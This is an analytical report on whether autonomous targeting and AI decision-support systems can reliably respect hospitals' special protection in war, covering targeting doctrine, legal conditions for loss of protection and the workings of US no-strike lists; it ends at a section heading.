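# Can autonomous targeting systems reliably respect the special protection of hospitals?

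## What would it mean for a machine to respect a hospital's protection?

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, protect hospitals more strongly than ordinary civilian buildings. Nobody may attack a school or a block of flats unless it has become a military objective, meaning that it effectively contributes to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A hospital also has special protection (the Red Cross calls it "specific protection"), which it can lose only if a strict sequence of conditions are met. The first is that someone uses the hospital for an act harmful to the enemy, which is a use outside its humanitarian duties that helps or hinders military operations.

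Two broad kinds of software now help apply these rules. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's definition is nearly the same. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, calls the department's definition the most commonly cited one, but notes that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees. A decision-support system finds, ranks or checks possible targets but leaves the decision to people.

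Three general rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and to choose means of attack that reduce the harm.

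These duties fall on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, insists in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that machines may carry out technical tasks, but it is the humans using the system who must comply with the law. So "a machine that respects a hospital's protection" is shorthand for a machine that people can rely on as much as they actually do while still meeting their own duties towards the hospital.

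### From detection to attack

American targeting doctrine is a convenient model because it is public and detailed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a six-phase cycle in which a commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, staff match weapons to those targets, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly the mission, and analysts assess the result. Targets that planners know about in advance go through the whole cycle, which is called deliberate targeting. Targets identified too late for that go through a faster procedure called dynamic targeting, normally used within the current 24-hour period.

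Take an invented case. At night, a drone's camera picks up trucks unloading crates behind a long, low building. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, from 2021, divides what follows into six steps:

1. Find. Sensors detect something that may be a target, here the trucks and the building.
2. Fix. Analysts turn more sensors on it to establish what it is and exactly where it is.
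3. Track. Sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, the staff may have to go back to the start.
4. Target. Staff choose a weapon and an intended effect, review the restrictions and obtain approval. The restrictions include the law of war, the collateral damage estimate (a calculation of the likely harm to people and places nearby) and the no-strike list (a register of places that nobody may attack unless their status is formally changed).
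5. Engage. Staff confirm that the target is hostile, and the order goes to whoever operates the weapon.
6. Assess. Sensors gather evidence of what the strike did, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

Suppose the building is a clinic and the crates hold medicine. The targeting staff have two main chances to find this out. They can observe the building in the fix step, but they may not recognize a clinic that occupies a former school and still looks like one. They can also check records in the target step, but a clinic that opened last week may not be listed.

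The Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional characteristics, which describe what the target does. It warns that function is often hard to discern because nobody can observe it directly. Being a hospital is a functional characteristic, so hospitals are hard to identify just by looking. A red cross on the roof or an ambulance bay is evidence that a building is a hospital, but many working hospitals have neither.

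Time pressure makes this problem worse, because the formal check that protects hospitals is part of the target step, which a commander in a hurry has the most reason to shorten. The Air Force notes that this step can be the longest of the six, and that staff can save time by running it in parallel with other steps. Some targets allow only minutes for the whole process. If the aircraft that finds the target is armed, the target and engage steps may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. The Air Force lists harm to non-combatants and compliance with the law of war among the risks that commanders must weigh when they compress the decision.

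### Three places for a machine

A machine can enter this sequence by proposing targets, by checking them against protected sites, or by choosing and striking them itself.

Much of the present activity is in proposing targets. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), armed forces now use decision-support systems mainly upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluating attacks. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the different military uses of the technology, argues that target recommendations let people offload the weightiest decision, and that the way software presents a recommendation can incline them to accept it even when the decision is formally theirs. The ICRC describes a related tendency called automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output even when other information available to them calls it into question, especially under stress.

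Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, follows an invented strike through such a process. Software scanning satellite images flags trucks at a disused community centre. A machine translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon". Another program scores the phone's presumed owner seven out of ten for membership of the enemy army, which just meets the threshold. The analyst, who has three minutes to decide, skips part of the evidence and confirms the target. Each program's output becomes the next one's input, so the analyst approves a conclusion that no person has worked out. The scenario is fiction by people who distrust the technology, and it doesn't show how often such things happen.

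Checking is the role with the most obvious promise for hospitals. The ICRC, which wants strict legal limits on autonomous weapons, also suggests that armed forces build tools to alert them to the presence of civilians or to recognise protective emblems (the red cross, red crescent or red crystal that marks medical sites). A hospital that the software overlooks is no worse off than before, as long as staff keep checking for themselves. If they start to treat the lack of an alert as clearance, they will miss the same hospitals the software does.

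Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal force, they write, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if a human acts on it. An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a target profile, a programmed description. It need not use AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Because nobody reviews the weapon's choice before it strikes, people must do any checking that protects a hospital before launch or build it into the weapon. For that reason, the ICRC holds that users must be able to predict the weapon's effects with reasonable certainty.

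Blanchard and Bruun add that the two kinds of system can be hard to distinguish in practice. A person who approves every target the system proposes within seconds of seeing it protects a hospital little more than an autonomous weapon would.

### How strikes come to hit hospitals

The fuller of the two main public counts is *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026), by the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of health, aid and human rights organisations. It lists 2,546 incidents of violence against health care or obstruction of it in 33 countries and territories in 2025. At least 790 of these incidents damaged or destroyed a health facility.

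The research group Insecurity Insight compiles both figures from media reports, aid agencies and partner organisations. Software finds candidate incidents, and trained staff decide which to include. They follow the World Health Organization's definition of an attack on health care, which includes threats and obstruction as well as physical violence, but count only acts by parties to a conflict. "Facility" covers pharmacies, laboratories and warehouses as well as hospitals, and the damage includes arson and looting, which no targeting system would have prevented. The figure of 790 counts occasions when facilities were damaged, but the letter from the Coalition's co-chairs at the front of the report wrongly gives it as "790 hospitals". *A Decade of Failure* (Amon and Haar, 2026), by the same co-chairs, gives it correctly.

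The Coalition regards its totals as a minimum and warns against ranking countries by them, because reporting is far easier in some wars than in others. The World Health Organization's system recorded 1,385 attacks for the same year. When researchers compared the two datasets incident by incident for 2017, they found similar totals but an overlap of only 12.9 per cent, which suggests that both miss many attacks. The violence has continued, and a UN (2026) summary of a press briefing on 14 August gives 914 recorded attacks and at least 911 deaths so far that year.

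Drones account for a growing share of the violence affecting health care. The Coalition counted 410 incidents in 2025 in which drone-delivered explosives affected health care, up from 286 in 2024. It describes these drones as remotely piloted, so the increase doesn't show whether autonomous attacks are rising.

The counts cannot show the reason for each strike, which matters most for the present question. The four main possibilities are that the attacker mistakes the hospital for something else, damages it in a strike on something nearby, knows it is a hospital but says it has lost its protection, or sets out to hit a hospital as such. The Coalition's material contains signs of most of these: blast damage over wide areas, hospitals in Myanmar that the army occupied and other parties then attacked, and, in Insecurity Insight's *Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition* summary, hospitals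 that attackers targeted strategically. But attackers rarely explain themselves, and nobody can divide the 790 cases among the four categories. The categories also overlap, since a claim that a hospital had lost its protection may be true, an honest mistake, or a cover for a deliberate attack.

Better machines are most clearly useful when an attacker mistakes a hospital for a military target, because that attacker does not want to hit a hospital and would stop if told. Software could identify the hospital in time by comparing every proposed target with several maps, reading an emblem in poor light or detecting steady ambulance traffic. It could also introduce new mistakes, and at a faster rate, so any gain needs to be measured.

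Software can partly help protect hospitals from damage caused by nearby strikes. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts that software may help commanders choose weapons that do less incidental harm. A better estimate protects a nearby hospital only if the hospital is in the data and the commander is willing to change the plan in response. It doesn't help when a force fires heavy explosives into a town and already accepts the harm this will cause.

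When an attacker claims that a hospital has lost its protection, the dispute is over what people are doing inside the building, not whether it is a hospital. The attacker must also show that this activity amounts to an act harmful to the enemy and that the remaining conditions have been met. Machines can gather evidence on some of these questions, and software could perhaps block a strike until someone had recorded a warning. But much of the assessment requires judgement. An 80 per cent chance that fighters are in the basement, for example, does not settle whether anyone may bomb the wards above them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of the danger that statistical inference will replace the qualitative judgements the law requires and gradually lower the standard of protection.

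Better recognition of hospitals does not prevent deliberate attacks on them, and it may make those attacks easier, because software that can find hospitals to avoid them can also be used to target them. A hard block on striking listed hospitals might stop a reckless subordinate, but it will not stop the commander who controls the software.

How much machines could reduce the total harm therefore depends on what share of strikes each cause accounts for, which is unknown. Anyone who promises a large reduction is assuming, usually without saying so, that most strikes are honest mistakes.

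### What "reliably" has to specify

A targeting system can make two kinds of error about hospitals. It can miss a hospital, by failing to recognise it as protected, or raise a false alarm, by treating a lawful target as a protected hospital. A missed hospital can lead to the deaths of patients and staff, and then to the loss of care for everyone who relied on it. In the UN (2026) transcript of the August briefing, a World Health Organization official cites a study of 69 attacks in north-west Syria, which found that outpatient consultations fell by 51 per cent the day after an attack and stayed lower for up to 37 days. A false alarm lets a military target go, which may lead to deaths elsewhere, and enough false alarms will teach users to ignore the warnings. Neither error rate means much without the other, because a system that treated every building as a hospital would never miss one.

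The error rate also depends on what misses are counted against. A developer might count them per image, per hospital in the area, per target proposed or per strike carried out, and the same software can look excellent on one of these measures and poor on another. Developers should count misses per strike, because strikes cause the harm.

The conditions in which a system is used may matter more than either. The ICRC points out that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins, because each side adapts and tries to deceive the other. Fighting also changes the hospitals themselves. In Gaza, it has damaged all 36 hospitals, and only half still function even partially, according to the same World Health Organization official. A system that recognises intact, well-lit, clearly marked hospitals on a test range may not recognise damaged ones. An ICRC (2026) factsheet also describes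 a trend towards loosening the limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons. This trend widens the range of conditions that any test would have to cover.

The reliability of a decision-support system also depends on the person using it. An error rate for the software alone doesn't account for an analyst with three minutes to review a target, who may catch a hospital the software missed or may approve the strike. A claim worth testing would have to cover the software and the analyst together. It might specify trained staff with ten minutes for each target in a city under bombardment, and state that no more than a given share of the strikes they approve will hit working hospitals, marked or unmarked, that the system failed to flag. It would also state that the system will wrongly hold up no more than a given share of lawful strikes.

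## When does a hospital lose its protection?

An attacker may strike a hospital only if the hospital has both lost its special protection and become a military objective. Military manuals often don't clearly distinguish these conditions, as Jourdan (2026) notes in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, so readers can easily assume that any misuse of a hospital makes it a target.

In the order in which a commander must apply them, the conditions for attacking a hospital are:

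1. Someone is using it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit an act harmful to the enemy.
2. The attacker has warned the other side to stop, and has set a reasonable time limit wherever that is appropriate.
3. The harmful act has continued regardless. At this point special protection ends.
4. The hospital, or the part of it under attack, meets the definition of a military objective.
5. The attack meets the general rules of proportionality and precaution.

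An attack is unlawful if it fails any of these conditions, though one point about warnings is disputed. US forces must also follow a formal procedure to change the hospital's status on their no-strike list.

The first three conditions appear in nearly the same words in several treaties. Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention sets them out for military medical units, limiting the protection in Article 19. Article 19 of the Fourth Convention does the same for civilian hospitals, limiting the protection in Article 18. Articles 12 and 13 of Additional Protocol I restate the rule for international wars, and Article 11 of Additional Protocol II restates it for civil wars. Rule 28 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, covers both kinds of war. The military-objective test comes from Article 52 of Protocol I, and the duties of precaution come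 from Article 57. The United States has not joined Protocol I, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, treats the relevant parts of both articles as customary law.

Special protection covers only medical facilities that belong to a party to the conflict or have its authorisation, as Gillard (2026) points out in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a study for the think tank Chatham House. A volunteer clinic without this authorisation is still a civilian building, so nobody may attack it unless it becomes a military objective, but the special rule on warnings does not apply to it.

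### Acts harmful to the enemy

No treaty defines "acts harmful to the enemy". The usual test is whether the act helps or hinders military operations. This is the ICRC's own interpretation, as its legal advisers Rao and Breitegger (2025) explain in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*. The test is broad, and the act need not be serious. It is limited by the requirement that the act fall outside the hospital's humanitarian duties and by a list of things that do not count as harmful.

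| Harmful to the enemy | Not harmful to the enemy |
|---|---|
| Firing at enemy forces, other than in self-defence | Staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients |
| Setting up a firing position | Posting armed guards |
| Storing arms and ammunition | Holding small arms taken from the wounded until staff can hand them over |
| Sheltering able-bodied fighters | Treating wounded or sick fighters |
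| Running a military observation post | Using medical electronics that happen to disturb military communications |
| Deliberately blocking a bridge with an ambulance | An ambulance breaking down on a bridge |

The first four exceptions are in Article 13 of Protocol I. Article 22 of the First Convention and Article 19 of the Fourth together contain the same four. Gillard and Jourdan derive the last two from the idea of humanitarian duties. The 2019 US Army and Marine Corps handbook *FM 6-27* adds that a medical unit does not automatically lose its protection when fighters come in briefly to visit or drop off the wounded, or when a military vehicle brings them.

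Each entry on the left has a counterpart on the right that a sensor could easily confuse with it. Rifles in a storeroom may be an arms dump, or they may belong to wounded patients. Gillard describes a hospital that admits many wounded fighters after a battle. An enemy tracking their phones may mistake the cluster of signals for a communications unit.

A hospital does not lose its protection because someone plans to misuse it. Jourdan reasons that a warning is meant to get people to stop the misuse, which they cannot do before it has begun. Even a reliable forecast that fighters will move into a hospital next week therefore does not end its protection.

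It is harder to decide whether a hospital loses protection when it shields a military objective. The ICRC counts placing a medical unit next to a military objective to deter an attack on that objective as a harmful act. *Critique of the ICRC* objects to the idea that a hospital could lose protection merely because of its location. Jourdan takes a middle position. If a force moves a field clinic beside its ammunition depot as a shield, it is using the clinic, and the clinic can lose its special protection. If it parks a rocket launcher beside an existing hospital, it breaks the law but has not used the hospital, which stays protected. The launcher remains a lawful target as long as the expected harm to the hospital is not excessive. His argument relies heavily on the treaties' verb "use", and a court might give that word less weight. But the result seems right, since a large hospital cannot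 move away from a launcher.

### What a warning must contain

A warning gives someone the chance to investigate the accusation and, if it is true, end the misuse. Gillard writes that it must therefore describe the conduct in enough detail to check, including where and when it happens. A general reference to "military operations" in the hospital is not enough. The treaties do not specify a recipient, and she recommends telling the hospital's managers, the authority that licensed it and the force responsible for the misuse. The attacker can use any channel that works, including a phone call or a leaflet. It must give the warning even if it expects the other side to ignore it.

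A message is sometimes enough to get fighters to move away from a medical facility. In Yemen, one party told a medical organisation that members of an armed group had gathered near one of its facilities, and the managers persuaded the group to move.

A detailed warning reveals what attackers know and perhaps how they learned it. Maon (2026), legal director of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), holds in *Attacks on the medical mission* that detail matters more than protecting intelligence sources or keeping tactical surprise. Gillard would let the attacker send a full account to the hospital's managers and a vaguer one to the fighters. This compromise helps less where the fighters control the hospital, because they will probably learn whatever the managers learn.

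A reasonable deadline depends on the danger. Weapons hidden in a storeroom far from any fighting justify a longer deadline than gunfire from a window. The deadline must leave time to verify the accusation and act on it. Rao and Breitegger also want time to evacuate patients where possible. Gillard is wary of making evacuation part of the rule, because moving patients is dangerous and because usually only part of a hospital loses its protection.

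In practice, attackers seldom give warnings. Gillard found no reports of warnings before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar, and she judges that Israel's public warnings in Gaza did not identify the alleged acts clearly enough. Accusations of such acts are much more common, sometimes after the attack, and no independent body exists to check them.

### Can an attacker ever skip the warning?

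The Red Cross holds that military necessity never excuses an attacker from giving a warning. Rao and Breitegger compare the rule for hospitals with the ordinary duty in Article 57 to warn civilians of an attack, which applies "unless circumstances do not permit". The hospital rule has no such exception. Its words "in all appropriate cases" apply to the time limit, so an attacker may shorten the deadline but must still warn. Rao and Breitegger accept that the attacker loses the advantage of surprise, and think the rule is deliberately designed to put stopping the misuse first.

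The US military manual *FM 6-27*, citing the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, states that the duty to warn before using force against a misused medical unit does not stop individuals or units from exercising their right of self-defence. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE explains that a warning may not be a workable way to stop someone who is firing from a hospital.

The Red Cross has the better argument on the treaty text, since the drafters knew how to write an exception and did not write one here. But the Americans have the better argument about an actual firefight, because few people would blame a soldier who shot back at a sniper without first shouting a warning. The two positions are closer than they look. Gillard, who treats the duty to warn as very clear, also writes that when fighters attack from an ambulance, the warning goes to the people on board and the time limit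 is minimal. The two sides disagree mainly about how far self-defence stretches. An exception that covers only troops returning fire is small, but one that also covers an aircraft called in an hour later, or a strike on someone in the hospital who is directing fire from elsewhere, could remove most of the duty to warn.

### From lost protection to lawful target

If the misuse stops after the warning, the attacker may not take military action against the hospital. If it continues, the hospital loses its special protection, and the attacker may interfere with it in ways that were previously unlawful. Jourdan's examples are searching the building for weapons, seizing an ambulance that is gathering intelligence, and disrupting military signals sent from the site. Patients keep their own protection throughout, as do medical staff who are not committing the harmful acts.

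A hospital may be bombed only if its misuse also meets both parts of the military-objective test in Article 52(2), contribution and advantage. Gillard gives the example of fighters who draw electricity from a hospital to supply tunnels underneath it. She considers this a harmful act, but probably not one that makes that part of the hospital a military objective. Jourdan imagines a remote clinic that hides a cache of obsolete radios. Hiding them may be a harmful act, but destroying them would give the attacker no military advantage.

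Lawyers disagree about how often this gap matters. According to Jourdan, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I said that a medical unit used for harmful acts becomes a military objective. Its 2016 commentary keeps the tests separate but says it is "hard to conceive" of an act that would meet only one. Jourdan's cases show that such acts exist, though some of the cases are rather contrived. When fighters are shooting from a hospital's windows, both tests give the same answer. The gap matters more when the harmful use is real but minor, or when the evidence is weak.

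Usually only part of a hospital becomes a military objective, such as the room that holds the weapons, and any attack on it must still be proportionate. Lawyers told Michigan Public (2023) that a lone gunman firing from a hospital would not entitle an army to destroy the whole building and harm many civilians. Attackers must count the people who will later die or stay ill for lack of treatment, as well as those the blast kills. Gillard concludes that only a very limited operation against a hospital is ever likely to be lawful. Rao and Breitegger suggest that the separate duty to care for the wounded may further strengthen the case for keeping the hospital working.

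### How protection comes back

The treaties do not specify whether a hospital that loses its special protection can regain it. *Critique of the ICRC* criticizes a Red Cross commentary for concluding that it cannot, and argues that protection returns once the hospital goes back to purely humanitarian work. Jourdan reads the 2016 and 2025 commentaries as leaving the question open but leaning towards a temporary loss.

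The main argument for a temporary loss of protection is that it would be odd to treat hospitals worse than other civilian buildings. A house, for example, becomes a military objective while fighters use it and stops being one when they leave. Those who favour a permanent loss, at least after repeated misuse, worry that one side will move weapons out at each warning and back in a week later. Gillard would treat a run of incidents as one continuing act and require more than a pause before protection returns. Some have proposed that the side harmed by the misuse should formally re-authorise the hospital, but she reports that this has never happened.

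Even if a hospital lost its special protection permanently, the attacker would still need to show that it was a military objective at the moment of the attack, so past misuse could never justify a new strike by itself. A permanent loss would remove the ban on interfering with the hospital's work and the strict duty to warn, leaving only the weaker duty to warn in Article 57.

MSF's experience at Nasser hospital in Gaza gives some idea of what might restore trust. MSF suspended non-critical work there in January 2026 after its staff saw masked armed men and a suspected movement of weapons. It resumed the work in April after the authorities took steps that included restricting the entry of weapons and armed people. An enemy might well ask for more than this, since MSF is a charity and was making a decision about its own staff.

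### Doubt and honest mistakes

Commanders rarely know for certain what is happening inside a hospital. Under Article 57, they must do everything feasible to verify targets, meaning everything practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. If they still doubt whether a normally civilian building is contributing to military action, they must presume under Article 52(3) that it is not. Jourdan also cites a parallel rule for the earlier step of deciding whether a type of conduct counts as harmful to the enemy. If that is in doubt, the conduct does not count as harmful.

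Article 52(3) does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. It cannot mean any doubt at all, because some always remains. Jourdan describes a borderline case in which an attacker confirms that there is communications equipment in a hospital basement. The same enemy used similar equipment in an earlier war to run front-line operations from underground, but hospitals often use it too, and there is no evidence of how this equipment is being used now. He concludes that the advantage of destroying the basement is speculative, so the hospital is not a military objective. A match with past behaviour is a reason to investigate further, but it does not replace evidence of present use.

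The United States moved towards this standard in July 2023, when the Defense Department added a presumption of civilian status to its *Law of War Manual*. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, calls the revisions significant but thinks they create confusion about how to implement them. According to The Debrief, the new text also allows personnel short of time to act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

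If a commander verifies the target and is still wrong, the decision is judged in law by what was knowable at the time. The case usually cited is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944. In a passage quoted in Kohelet Policy Forum's *Hamas's Use of Human Shields and Israel's Response* (2024), the Nuremberg tribunal accepted that the destruction might well seem unnecessary in hindsight, but held itself "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". It acquitted him on that charge. The rule does not protect wilful ignorance. Maon, writing about proportionality, describes the test as what a reasonable commander "knew, or should have known".

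Rendulic's case was about criminal guilt, which is a separate question from whether the attack itself broke the law. According to Just Security, the duty to attack only military objectives does not depend on what the attacker believed, so hitting a civilian building by mistake is on its face a violation. In the American view, however, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is a military objective satisfies the duty. On either view, a sincere but careless belief does not make the strike lawful, and failing to verify the target is itself a violation. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness will seldom amount to one, although a US service member could still be court-martialed for dereliction of duty.

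The warning is also one of the best ways to verify how a hospital is being used. Rao and Breitegger expect it to expose false accusations before anyone acts on them. A commander who had time to warn but did not will struggle to show that a mistake about what was happening inside was reasonable.

### A hospital accused of housing an observation post

Rao and Breitegger imagine a missile strike, without warning, on a city's general hospital. The attackers say the hospital was a military observation post, which the hospital denies. The strike kills 27 patients and staff, and another 20 critically ill patients die during or soon after the evacuation. Suppose instead that the attackers had followed the law, starting from the following evidence, which is invented for this example. On three mornings, a drone films two people with a tripod on the roof of the east wing, and each time mortar shells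 land on the attackers' positions about ten minutes later.

The ICRC's list of harmful acts includes using a hospital as an observation post, as does the American list that Spencer quotes in *Hospitals Are Protected under International Law. But They Cannot Be "Off Limits"*. The ICRC's *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts* describes an observation post as one that transmits "information of military value", but the two people on the roof might be guards, or engineers surveying damage. The timing of their appearances suggests that they could be observers, so the attackers should check whether a radio on the roof transmits before each barrage, and whether the pair also appear on mornings without one. If the evidence stays ambiguous, the attackers must presume that the hospital is being used only as a hospital.

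Suppose they do find a radio signal and it matches the barrages. They then telephone the hospital's director and notify the health ministry and the opposing commander. They give the director the wing, the dates and the times, and ask for the two people to be gone by the following evening. On the American view, the attackers could skip this warning if they were acting in immediate self-defence. They can certainly fire back at the mortars that are firing at their troops, but it is much harder to call a strike on the roof immediate self-defence when they have spent three days filming it.

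The director might reply that the two are engineers repairing an aerial and send the work order. The attackers must then check again. If the two leave, no military response is lawful. If they are still there and reporting after the deadline, the hospital has lost its special protection. The attackers may jam the radio, and if that works, they have little reason to attack the building.

If jamming fails, the roof probably meets the military-objective test, because the spotters are guiding fire and removing them would reduce it. It would not if the front had moved out of mortar range. The wards below it are not a military objective in either case. With intensive care two floors below, the missile in Rao and Breitegger's story would almost certainly be disproportionate, while a sniper's shot at the spotters might be lawful. Article 57 also requires the attackers to call off the strike if it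 becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or still has special protection, so someone has to look at the roof again just before firing.

In Rao and Breitegger's story, the hospital partly reopens almost a year later, and the same forces raid it, claiming that the misuse never stopped and that the hospital no longer counts as a medical facility. To attack it lawfully, they would need evidence of what people are doing there now. If protection returned when the spotters left, the forces would also need to give a new warning.

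## How do no-strike lists work, and where can they fail?

A commander can apply the rules on hospitals only if someone on the staff knows that a building is a hospital. In the US armed forces, that knowledge comes largely from the no-strike list. Each place on the list, such as a hospital, is called a no-strike entity. The fullest public account of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015).

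The Joint Chiefs did not write the instruction for the public, and the Pentagon released it only later. The Joint Chiefs have also replaced it several times. The first version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), replaced a separate no-strike policy and a separate manual on estimating collateral damage. Version C replaced the 2015 text, version B, in April 2018, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) cite it in a syllabus for their course for collateral damage analysts. Version D followed in 2021. In the August 2026 syllabus for the same course, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite version E, dated 31 July 2024. They issued a new instruction on reducing civilian harm on the same day, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), so they may have revised the two together. Little else about version E is public. The 2015 text is therefore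 a better guide to the system's design than to its current settings, such as the age limits for imagery.

### How a hospital gets on the list

A hospital's record on the US no-strike list starts with a nomination. Military units, intelligence agencies, allies and other government departments are supposed to report the protected places they know of. For a hospital, the Joint Chiefs ask for its name, coordinates and outline, how long it will probably stay on the site and, if known, how many people work there and when. Reports go in through a Defense Intelligence Agency web portal, but the Joint Chiefs expect some to arrive by phone, fax or e-mail, or in person. Locations that aid groups send in can reach the list through this nomination process.

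A hospital's no-strike record needs the building's outline on the map, because software uses the outline to work out whether a bomb aimed at something else would reach the hospital. The Joint Chiefs want the same accuracy for a protected place as for a target, and they reject image maps with a resolution of five or ten metres as too coarse for the automated tools. A hospital on a military base needs its own outline and record. Staff must assume it is working as a hospital unless they can confirm otherwise.

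The record also needs a category code, the number for the facility's function. Hospitals are 43410, clinics are 43420 and blood banks are 43450. (Veterinary hospitals are 43470, so the list goes further than the special protection in the Geneva Conventions.) The code matters more than the name because staff generate the first draft of a no-strike list by searching the database for every record with one of a core set of codes. That search may miss a hospital with the wrong code.

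Code 43410 puts the hospital in Category I, the more sensitive of two groups, along with schools, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II covers places such as flats, markets and stadiums. The Joint Chiefs write that even Category I entities "may or may not be on the NSL" (the no-strike list), depending on factors such as whether the site also has a military use and whether the military advantage of an attack outweighs legal and policy concerns. Read literally, that is looser than the law, under which military advantage, however great, does not remove a hospital's special protection.

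Next, the Defense Intelligence Agency checks for inaccurate city-centre coordinates, several numbers or names for one place, numbers that do not match names, and wrong codes. The regional command should also run its own check. These checks catch inconsistent records, but they can miss outdated ones, such as a consistent record for a hospital that has since closed. If a place is in danger, the command may list it before verifying it. This order seems right, since staff can delete a mistaken entry later.

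The combatant commander, who leads US forces in the region, approves the no-strike list after staff consult lawyers, civil affairs officers and coalition liaisons. The command then distributes it, mainly through the Modernized Integrated Database, the intelligence database that holds the records. Units and allies without access to the database get the list by e-mail, web posting or military message.

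Each entry on a no-strike list must include at least a country code, an identification number, a suffix where the number needs one, the record's status, the category code, the name, the coordinates and the method that produced the coordinates. An entry does not have to include the hospital's outline or the date when someone last confirmed that the hospital was there. If a list has only the required fields, a reader cannot tell whether an entry dates from last week or from ten years ago.

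### Checking a target against the list

Staff compare targets with the no-strike list at several points. Whenever that list or a target list changes, the command looks for places that appear on both. In dynamic targeting, where a target may have been identified only minutes earlier, staff check each target against the no-strike list separately. The Joint Chiefs also require a check against the latest version before any attack. Staff can display the list as a layer on the maps they use to run the battle, so protected places appear beside proposed targets.

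If the target is on the no-strike list, forces cannot attack it until someone changes its status. A hospital next door to the target has less protection. Staff include it in the collateral damage estimate and look for a weapon or angle of attack that would spare it, but the commander may still go ahead if the expected harm is not excessive. The Joint Chiefs warn that the estimate should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target. The French forces' joint centre for doctrine (CICDE, 2014) similarly describes its estimation method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". In both forces, the estimate informs the commander's decision but does not bind it, so any firm limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the law, the rules of engagement or a no-strike list.

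Analysts can still notice a hospital missing from the list at this stage, because they must account for every building near the target unless it is clearly uninhabitable. The Joint Chiefs' examples of uninhabitable structures include "buildings with no roof" and dilapidated shacks. In a town under bombardment, those examples could describe a working hospital whose staff have moved the patients to the basement. A trained imagery analyst decides whether a building is habitable, and what it is for, only "if time permits".

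If analysts cannot establish how people use a group of tents, the Joint Chiefs tell them to assume the population density of poor rural housing. Analysts would therefore estimate that an unlisted field hospital with rows of patients held only a few families.

### Taking a hospital off the list

Suppose the command concludes that fighters have emptied the hypothetical hospital and turned it into a headquarters. It creates a second record for the site, with a "hostile" category code that describes the new use. The old record, with code 43410, stays in the database. The command then moves the hospital from the no-strike list to a target list and notes the time and the reason. Only the combatant commander or a designated representative may approve the change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise.

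If the building has a military use but still treats patients, the Joint Chiefs class it as a dual-use entity. It keeps its hospital code, and an analyst adds a remark about the military use. The command may strike the building for as long as the remark stands. Software would treat the building as an ordinary hospital if it read only the codes, or as a target if it looked only for remarks or hostile codes. Either result could mislead an operator who sees a single coloured dot on a map.

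The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, in a passage that appears in The Cipher Brief's *Russia's Response to U.S. Aid*, describes no-strike lists as lists of objects that need "additional review or higher-level approval" before an attack. The name is therefore slightly misleading, since listed objects can still be attacked with approval. A list's value depends on how careful the review is and how easily people can bypass it.

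US forces may attack a site without first moving it off the no-strike list if troops are under fire from it, or if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it for a military purpose and the need to strike is urgent. The Secretary of Defense can expressly limit this authority, and the law of war still applies in both cases. The exception for troops under fire fits the American view of self-defence. The exception for urgent strikes is harder to defend, because many fleeting targets are urgent and staff are most likely to misread a hospital when they are rushed. The formal change of status brings a senior officer into the decision, and this exception removes that step when the evidence has had the least scrutiny.

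The Joint Chiefs mention the legal duty to warn a hospital only in a footnote, which cites the Geneva Convention article on military medical units but not its civilian counterpart. In the main text, they explain that a protected place loses its status when someone uses it to advance military objectives, and give the example of a school that stores weapons. The procedure for changing a place's status doesn't require anyone to record that the other side received a warning or that the misuse continued after it, so a staff could follow every step and still bomb a hospital unlawfully.

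The procedure can also fail to restore protection when a hospital reopens. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews of a site that has lost its protection. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the command should have the protected record removed, which leaves only the target record in the database. Analysts are supposed to keep the deleted record under review. But if doctors return in the fourteenth month, the database will still list the building only as a target, even though past misuse alone cannot justify a new strike.

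### Where the list goes wrong

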